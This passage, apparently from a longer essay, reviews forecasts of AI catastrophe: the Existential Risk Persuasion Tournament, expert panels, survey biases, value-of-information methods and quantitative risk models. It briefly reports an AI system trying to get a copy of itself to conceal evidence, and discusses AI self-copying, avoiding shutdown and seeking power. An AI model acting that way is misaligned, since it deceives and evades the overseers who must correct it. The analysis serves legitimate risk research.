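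The largest attempt to apply these ideas is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

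The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it give the main results. The table shows median estimates for the period to 2100. The experts in the AI and nuclear war rows are specialists in those respective fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
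| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the Institute stresses, but the gaps for extinction are almost the same when expressed as ratios. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. So part of the gap on AI probably comes from a general difference in how likely people think unprecedented disasters are.

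Hardly anyone changed their mind during four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for confirmation and had little fear of being proved wrong. To support the second explanation, they point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come later and suddenly.

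Participants who commented on the announcement had simpler explanations for why the tournament didn't persuade more people. They had exchanged notes, often written hastily, and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. One had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and had forgotten the details by the time anyone responded. More conversation might have changed more minds.

Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of disaster. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is close to the median will predict the median well without knowing anything special about AI. The result therefore doesn't show that the lower probabilities are more accurate.

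### The first results

By mid-2025, researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The first three rows below cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

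| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and count the results as one surprise, they were about three times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would raise that factor to about 65.

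The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to green hydrogen or carbon capture. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

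Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

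The Institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, so it compared each person's accuracy on 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, which is unsurprising because most of the questions had little to do with extinction.

More questions will close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Institute has also announced a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' forecasts of AI progress, so that they can be checked more often than once every several years.

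### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended them. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

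The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed these changes to something other than the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress this century don't explain much of it either. The sceptics gave a 90% probability that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

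The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI can do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups' estimates by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not among the strong cruxes.

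The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what happens after AI overtakes people at most mental work. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

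Most of the disagreement disappeared when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group gave AI a 40% chance of causing such harm, and the sceptics gave it 30%. The two groups would therefore give very different advice to a government that cares only about this century, but similar advice to someone who cares equally about the next thousand years.

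These differences reflected different choices of reference class. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction.

A commenter on the report argued that if smart people with good forecasting records aren't persuaded by a long argument, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. It is some evidence, but those records come from short-term questions, and the 2022 superforecasters were later badly surprised by AI. The commenter also thinks the concerned group has more to lose by changing its mind, because people who work on AI safety would have to accept that their work matters less than they thought.

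The participants treated other people's opinions as evidence. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views is reasonable for each individual, but it makes their estimates less independent, which weakens the case for averaging them.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the kind of structured study that Beard and colleagues had asked for. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three Delphi rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. For the risks in their own field, they distributed probability across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They gave one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

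| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 at least 5% even with precautions. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave far lower figures, putting catastrophic risks by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%.

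Most of that difference may come from how catastrophe was defined. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, it had to kill a million people, cause over $100 billion in losses, or do intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $170 billion, would meet the financial criterion. A 12.8% chance that false information from AI does that much financial damage within five years is not alarming in the way that a 12.8% chance of it killing 800 million people would be.

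Combining the figures would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, could count under both of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues warn that nobody estimated the joint probability. The calculation that 18 risks of 10% each make at least one catastrophe 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸) assumes that the risks are independent.

The 95% interval for the first figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for errors that such experts share. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

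The ranking may be more useful than the percentages. The experts thought precautions would more than halve the risk from competition but reduce the risk from centralised power by much less. However, the instructions deliberately left the precautions vague, so two experts may have imagined quite different ones.

### Who answers, and what they see first

The people who answer a survey about catastrophe may not be typical of their field. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One commenter suspects that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project are more open than most to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

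If a fifth of a profession puts the risk from AI at 20% and everyone else puts it at 1%, the profession's mean estimate is 4.8% and its median is 1%.

| Worried people are | Worried share of respondents | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| as likely to respond as others | 20% | 4.8% | 1% |
| three times as likely | 43% | 9.1% | 1% |
| five times as likely | 56% | 11.6% | 20% |

The bias has little effect on the median until the worried group makes up half of the respondents, and then the median jumps. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the same kinds of people would keep responding. An organiser can do more by choosing people at random, paying them enough that most accept, and comparing early respondents with those who needed several reminders.

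The Institute picked the 22 people in the collaboration because they disagreed with each other, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% don't show how common either view is among AI researchers.

The format of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. A person who considers extinction "very unlikely" may write 1% on one form and one in a hundred million on the other. One commenter thinks the low-probability examples respondents saw influenced their answers more than the format did.

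An employee of the Institute expects a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public is so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the odds format lowered experts' answers by one order of magnitude instead of six, their 3% would become 0.3%, below the superforecasters' estimate.

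### Comparing things that have no unit

All these panels estimated probabilities or dates. A funder choosing between research projects also needs to know how valuable each one is, but research has no natural unit of value. One solution is to ask how many times as valuable one paper is as another. The answers are ratios, so any one paper can serve as the unit.

Comparisons can also be checked for consistency. If someone thinks paper A is worth 10 times as much as B, and B 5 times as much as C, she should think A is worth 50 times as much as C. If she says 8 when asked directly, her answers are inconsistent by a factor of about six. Linking 15 papers takes 14 comparisons, and asking her about any of the other 91 possible pairs tests how consistent she is. This is close to the kind of check Michell wants.

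In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two comparing pieces of research in pairs. A program turned their answers into a scale. Their valuations of the same work sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Individual researchers also gave inconsistent answers, and the value these implied for a work could depend heavily on what it was compared with.

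A funder could still average the six scales, preferably using logarithms so that one huge ratio doesn't dominate the result. But if one researcher thinks paper A is worth a thousand times as much as paper B, and a colleague thinks they are worth the same, the average is about 32, which neither of them believes. Asking them both what they think paper A achieved would be more useful.

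## Deciding which uncertainty is worth reducing

Interviews, surveys and safety tests cost money, and few people making decisions about AI can afford them all. Hubbard's five-step procedure therefore estimates the value of resolving each uncertainty before anyone tries to reduce it. That value is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew the answer first.

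### The cost of being wrong

In the earlier example, a company's advertising campaign has a 60% chance of earning $40 million and a 40% chance of losing $5 million. The expected opportunity loss of a choice is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong.

- If the company approves the campaign, it has a 40% chance of losing $5 million, so the expected opportunity loss is $2 million.
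- If it rejects the campaign, it has a 60% chance of missing out on $40 million, so the expected opportunity loss is $24 million.

Approving is clearly better, but it still has an expected opportunity loss of $2 million. Knowing the outcome in advance would eliminate that loss, so perfect information is worth $2 million to the company.

No real study provides perfect information, so $2 million is the most one could be worth. Suppose a market test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the campaign would work. A bad result raises the chance of failure from 40% to 73%. But the campaign can earn eight times what it can lose, so it is worth running unless failure is more than 89% likely (40/45). The company would go ahead after either result, so the test is worth nothing. If the test were right 95% of the time, a bad result would raise the chance of failure to 93% and the company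 would cancel, which makes that test worth about $700,000.

### When the unknown is a quantity

In a second version of the example, the campaign still costs $5 million and each sale brings in $25, so the company breaks even at 200,000 sales. A marketing expert's 90% interval for sales is 100,000 to 1 million.

The company should approve again, and will regret it only if sales fall below 200,000. To price that risk, a computer can cut the range into thousands of narrow slices, multiply the loss in each slice by its probability, and add up the results. For a normal distribution there is also a formula:

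value of perfect information = k × σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here k is the $25 lost for each missing sale, and σ is the standard deviation, 900,000/3.29, or about 273,600 sales. The midpoint of the range is z = 1.28 standard deviations above the break-even point. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. The result is about $325,000, because the campaign has a 10% chance of missing its break-even point and loses $3.2 million on average when it does.

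*How to Measure Anything* gives about $337,000. The small difference matters less than the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution allows negative sales, which are impossible, and counting them as zero lowers the value to $269,000. A lognormal distribution, which is skewed and never falls below zero, raises it to $395,000. All these distributions fit the expert's interval, and under any of them the company shouldn't spend a million dollars on market research.

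The value of information depends heavily on where the break-even point lies. If the campaign cost $13.75 million, the break-even point would be 550,000 sales, in the middle of the range. Perfect information would then be worth $2.7 million, although the company's uncertainty about sales would be unchanged.

The same calculation for the machine lease in Hubbard's simulation example shows that the value can be spread unevenly. The factory has to save $400,000 a year to break even.

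| Quantity | 90% interval | Value of knowing it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Units made per year | 15,000 to 35,000 | $5,700 |
| Maintenance savings per unit | $10 to $20 | $100 |
| Labour savings per unit | −$2 to $8 | $100 |
| Raw material savings per unit | $3 to $9 | less than $1 |

If everything else went as expected, the machine would have to add $5 per unit to labour costs before the lease lost money, although the possibility of negative labour savings might worry a manager most. Knowing all four quantities would be worth about $10,600, nearly twice the total value of knowing each one separately, because several small shortfalls can together cause a loss that none would cause alone.

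Once an estimate is clearly on one side of the threshold, more precision has no value for the decision. Hubbard often aims to spend about 10% of the value of perfect information on a measurement, and as little as 2% on very large projects. He then recalculates, because the first few observations usually reduce uncertainty the most.

### The measurement inversion

By 1999, Hubbard had analysed about 20 large IT investments, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables, and had calculated the value of knowing each variable, which for most was zero. Clients had usually never measured the variables most worth knowing, and had spent the most time on ones with little or no value. He later noticed the same pattern, which he calls the measurement inversion, in 40 more projects, including some in military logistics and venture capital.

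One of his examples is a British insurer that employed three or four people full time to count "function points", a measure of software complexity used to predict how much work a project would take. Across the more than 300 projects in the insurer's records, the counts changed the project managers' first guesses but on average brought them no closer to the truth.

That case is convincing because the insurer knew how much work each project had actually taken. The general claim is much weaker because it relies on one consultant's account of his own clients. He sells the remedy, and the clients may have hired him because they were struggling to measure something.

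The pattern could also arise because firms had already reduced their uncertainty about the variables they measured most. If a firm has tracked its development costs carefully for years, its remaining uncertainty about them is small, so further information about them is worth little, even if they were the right thing to measure. To rule this out, someone would have to calculate the value of information before the clients started measuring. Hubbard also calculated the value of measuring each variable separately, which can miss the value of measuring several together, as in the lease.

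### Whose threshold

To apply this to AI, suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can release a model now or spend $200 million on a delay that would fix any dangerous flaw. A flawed model would do $10 billion of damage, so delaying is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 2%. The company thinks the chance is 1%.

If a safety test that is right 90% of the time gave a bad result, that chance would rise to 8%, which is enough to justify the delay. The test is worth about $68 million. An equally accurate test would be worthless to the advertiser, whose threshold is much further from its current estimate.

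Now suppose the company had to pay for only $1 billion of the damage and the public would suffer the rest. The company's threshold would then be 20%, so it would release the model after either result. The test would still be worth $68 million to society but nothing to the company, which is one argument for having someone else pay for it and act on the result.

### Looking for informative questions

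Nobody has a price list like Hubbard's for extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a related approach, looking for nearer-term events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change the estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Most interviews traced a path through three successive dates. The answers form a "conditional tree", whose branches show how likely extinction would be after each combination of events. Interviewees were eligible for $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the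 most valuable questions.

A team of writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with exact criteria. One expert imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, followed by a feeble response. The finished question has five possible triggers. It resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems stop at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The criteria leave out the feeble response, which was part of what worried the expert.

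Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. All eight were sceptics who had taken part in the Institute's eight-week collaboration with people worried about AI. A separate group of 11 worried experts each answered a few of the shortlisted questions.

The score measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If U is extinction, c is the event, and H is Shannon's entropy, then

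value of information = H(U) − [P(c) × H(U given c) + P(not c) × H(U given not c)]

This equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old. McCaslin and colleagues describe their score in these terms. Dividing it by H(U) gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. For example, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. They gave the question about people locked out of voting, banking or travel a 0.5% chance of resolving "yes", in which case they would have raised their extinction estimate to 10%. The answer is expected to reduce the entropy from 0.0114 to 0.0085 bits, removing 25% of this person's uncertainty.

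A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much an answer should change the disagreement between two people. In its simplest form it is

gap now − [P(c) × gap if c happens + P(not c) × gap if it doesn't]

Suppose Anna puts the probability of extinction at 20% and Bob puts it at 1%. Anna thinks another event is 80% likely, and would move her extinction estimate to 24% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Bob thinks the same event is 10% likely, and would move his estimate to 5.5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The gap between them, now 19 points, would shrink to 18.5 if the event happens and to 3.5 if it doesn't. If we take the midpoint of their forecasts, 45%, as the chance of the event, the value of discrimination, which is the expected reduction in the gap, is about 9 points.

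Anna and Bob can expect to converge only because they disagree about how likely the event is. If they agreed on that, the expected gap could not shrink, because each person's possible future estimates must average out to their current one. A good test of a disagreement is therefore an event that one side expects and the other doesn't.

The table shows the average share of uncertainty that each group expected an answer to remove.

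| Event | By | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
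| Experts think small groups will be able to afford an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, but safety is difficult and neglected | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Even the best questions would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The ranking is also fragile. The superforecasters' average of 3.6% includes the person who expected to lose 25% of their uncertainty, and the other seven average about 0.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions within either group.

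The comparison with existing questions is more persuasive. The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess scored 0.00% for informativeness.

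This resembles Hubbard's inversion, since forecasters gave most attention to questions that revealed little about extinction. But people may follow a question about chess because they like chess, and the sites weren't meant to find warning signs of extinction.

### What the answers have shown so far

Most of the shortlisted questions have deadlines between 2030 and 2070, so few can resolve "no" soon. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction, four of the most informative events, and how likely extinction would be if each event did or did not happen.

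One of the shortlisted questions, about deceptive behaviour by an AI system before 2030, may already have met its criteria. A leading AI company can meet them by reporting such behaviour in one of its own most advanced systems. OpenAI has reported attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, which arguably qualifies. In 2023, the superforecasters gave this question a 32% chance of resolving "yes" and the experts gave it 66%. On average, the superforecasters expected a "yes" to multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 3.2, while the experts expected a multiple of only 1.1. Asking both groups again would show whether they update as they predicted.

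There is some reason to doubt the forecasts of how much each event would change the superforecasters' estimates. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, and the group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. Most events on the shortlist were expected to change the superforecasters' estimates by less than that. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have caused the increase.

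A high score also doesn't make a question useful for a particular decision. Suppose an official puts the probability of extinction at 0.25% and would support a costly regulation only if it were above 1%. If developers had to disable a power-seeking AI system, the superforecasters' average update would multiply her estimate by 2.4, to 0.6%. She would have learned a lot, but she would still oppose the regulation. And if the event could come as late as 2050, waiting for it wouldn't help her with a vote next year.

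### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a decision made during the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He asks what a similar calculation implies for AI.

In his model, people choose how much income to give up until a single moment of danger arrives. If they survive it, they live out the rest of their lives. Spending a total of y years' worth of GDP reduces the risk of extinction to

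δ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^y]

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the share of that removable part that one year's GDP would remove. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
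| Share of that removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, treating every value in each range as equally likely.

| Assumptions | Average spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
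|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges above | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Same, but people also value a future population as large as today's | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Same as the first row, but with a risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the first row, fewer than 2% of the runs fall between zero and 1% of GDP, so the model almost always recommends either a great deal of spending or none. If that were right, a government could decide to spend at least 1% without knowing the risk precisely. That would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to Gilson (2026), in *What’s the Price Tag for Preventing an AI Apocalypse?*

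However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values people's remaining life after those ten years at about 120 years of income, so the reduction is worth 0.33% × 120, or about 0.4 years of income. People would pay about four times what the reduction is worth to them.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this version of the paper, dated March 2025. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but compares only one year's cost with the value of a life. If the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline and later dollars buy less, so the best amount to spend is zero. In a rough recalculation with Jones's ranges, about 15% of the combinations justify any spending, instead of 67%. With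 a risk of up to 10%, about half do.

The corrected model still supports large spending if the danger is great enough. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile when the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%. People who study AI disagree about whether the risk is above that threshold, so in this model finding out would be valuable. Valuing future generations would lower the threshold.

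The effectiveness of spending, ξ, matters just as much, because the model multiplies it by the risk. Jones gives ξ a range from 0% to 99%, so its value is essentially unknown. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy. The commenter also worried that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, since many people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse. Jones's formula excludes that possibility by assuming that more spending never raises the risk.

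Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety. They ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid the risk, which doesn't establish whether the spending would reduce it. They also find that the planner might accept the risk of extinction for enormous wealth if there is no limit to how much good extra consumption can do, and observing AI will not determine whether such a limit exists.

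Finding out whether a safety technique works could cost a funder less than learning more about the probability of doom, the focus of public debate about AI. She might pay for a small trial and check whether the technique reduces dangerous behaviour in tests. A failure could save her from a much larger mistake, although success would not prove that the technique works on more capable systems.

### When the calculation cannot start

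A government choosing between two budgets can calculate the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction, but a reader who only wants to know whether to worry can't, because there is no opportunity loss without a decision.

The calculation also fails if people would interpret any result as support for what they already believe. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, experts thought extinction was more likely if there was an early warning, such as AI locking people out of banking or voting. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a warning could reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The commenter added that the most dangerous AI systems might be good at avoiding any warning. One person could therefore treat an incident as proof of danger, and the lack of one as proof that AI systems are hiding the danger, while another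 could treat the same incident as the warning that will get governments to prevent a disaster.

To prevent this, people can write down in advance what they would believe after each result. If someone puts the risk at 10% and would still say 10% after either result, the test has no value to her. If she would say 15% after an incident and 12% without one, she is contradicting herself, because her current estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. She can resolve this by raising her estimate now or deciding which result would lower it.

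## From test results to estimates of harm

People can state in advance how a test result would change their estimate only if they have some idea of how the tested ability leads to harm. AI companies test whether their systems can find flaws in software or solve hard problems in virology, and many of their safety rules require extra protection once a score passes a threshold. But the score describes only the AI system, and the harm also depends on who uses the system, what they want, and how well their targets are defended. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which sets out the steps from a source of danger to the damage, with a probability or an amount for each step.

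### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear regulators went through a similar change half a century ago. They used to argue that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, so they didn't need to estimate probabilities. In 1966, experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers. From then on, regulators needed numerical estimates to show that severe accidents were improbable enough.

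The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the failure, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone.

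In an example with invented numbers, the event tree starts when a plant loses its outside power, which happens once every ten years. If the backup power also fails, operators have to cool the core without electricity, and they fail one time in 20. The fault tree for the backup power has an AND gate for its two generators, which each fail one time in 50, and an OR gate for contaminated fuel, which stops both generators one time in 1,000.

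- Both generators fail: 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.0004
- Backup power fails: 1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0014
- Core damage per year: 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.05 = 0.000007

Seven in a million is well below the Commission's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. More than two-thirds of the risk comes from bad fuel, though an inspector might have worried more about a broken generator.

The real study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked its figures, and the Commission partly rejected them in 1979. That same year, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from the kind of minor events the study had identified. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its own work, concludes from this that even poor estimates can be useful, because critics can attack each written assumption separately.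 That is fair, but an engineer can test a generator a thousand times, whereas most of the numbers in a model of AI misuse have to come from somebody's judgement.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for building such models for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed it on cyberattacks and hope to extend it to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It has six steps:

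1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a few that are common or plausible.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
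4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score. The change is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates through a Monte Carlo simulation of a Bayesian network.

For the third step, SaferAI relies on incident reports and past attack rates, and has a specialist review the result. To check whether one reviewer was paying attention, it falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and subtler errors would be harder to spot.

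For the fourth step, SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that are cheap to run again. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would provide more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results are little help in assessing the next AI system.

The fifth step links the benchmark score to real-world outcomes. Experts look at a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that system would complete a certain step of an attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the IDEA protocol, and the modellers fill in the values between them.

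Suppose that the experts have considered one type of fraud and one AI system. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI system | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of completing step one | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Chance of completing step two, after step one | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
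| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $40.5 million | 4.05 |

AI raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,800 and the number of successes from 50 to 162. The damage quadruples, although no single factor rises by more than half. A company that tested only whether its system helps with step two would have seen a five-percentage-point improvement and might have concluded that the system was harmless.

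SaferAI works out how much each factor contributes by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The logarithm of the total increase, 4.05, is 1.40, and the logarithm of the increase in attempts, 1.5, is 0.41, so the extra attempts account for 29% of the total increase. The two steps of the attack together account for 42%, the damage per success for 16%, and the number of groups for 13%.

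### What a Bayesian network adds

As with Carlsmith's premises, the 25% for step two has to be the chance of success given success at step one. Suppose it is instead the average for all groups, half of which are skilled. Skilled groups complete step one 30% of the time and step two 40% of the time, while the others complete each step 10% of the time. The averages are still 20% and 25%, and their product is 5%. But the true chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 6.5%.

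A Bayesian network represents this with a separate node for skill, which has arrows to both steps. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. An analyst can also reason backwards, from a completed step to the group's skill. If a group has completed step one, the chance that it is skilled rises from 50% to 75%, which raises its chance of completing step two to 32.5%.

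These tables grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and nobody has data for most of them. The arrows also can't run in a circle, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

SaferAI keeps its networks simple. Experts estimate each step assuming the attack has succeeded so far, which avoids the mistake in the example. The modellers otherwise treat the factors as independent given the AI system's benchmark scores. In each run of the simulation, they draw all the values from one expert's answers, so a run can reflect that expert's pessimism about several factors at once.

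### Nine types of cyberattack

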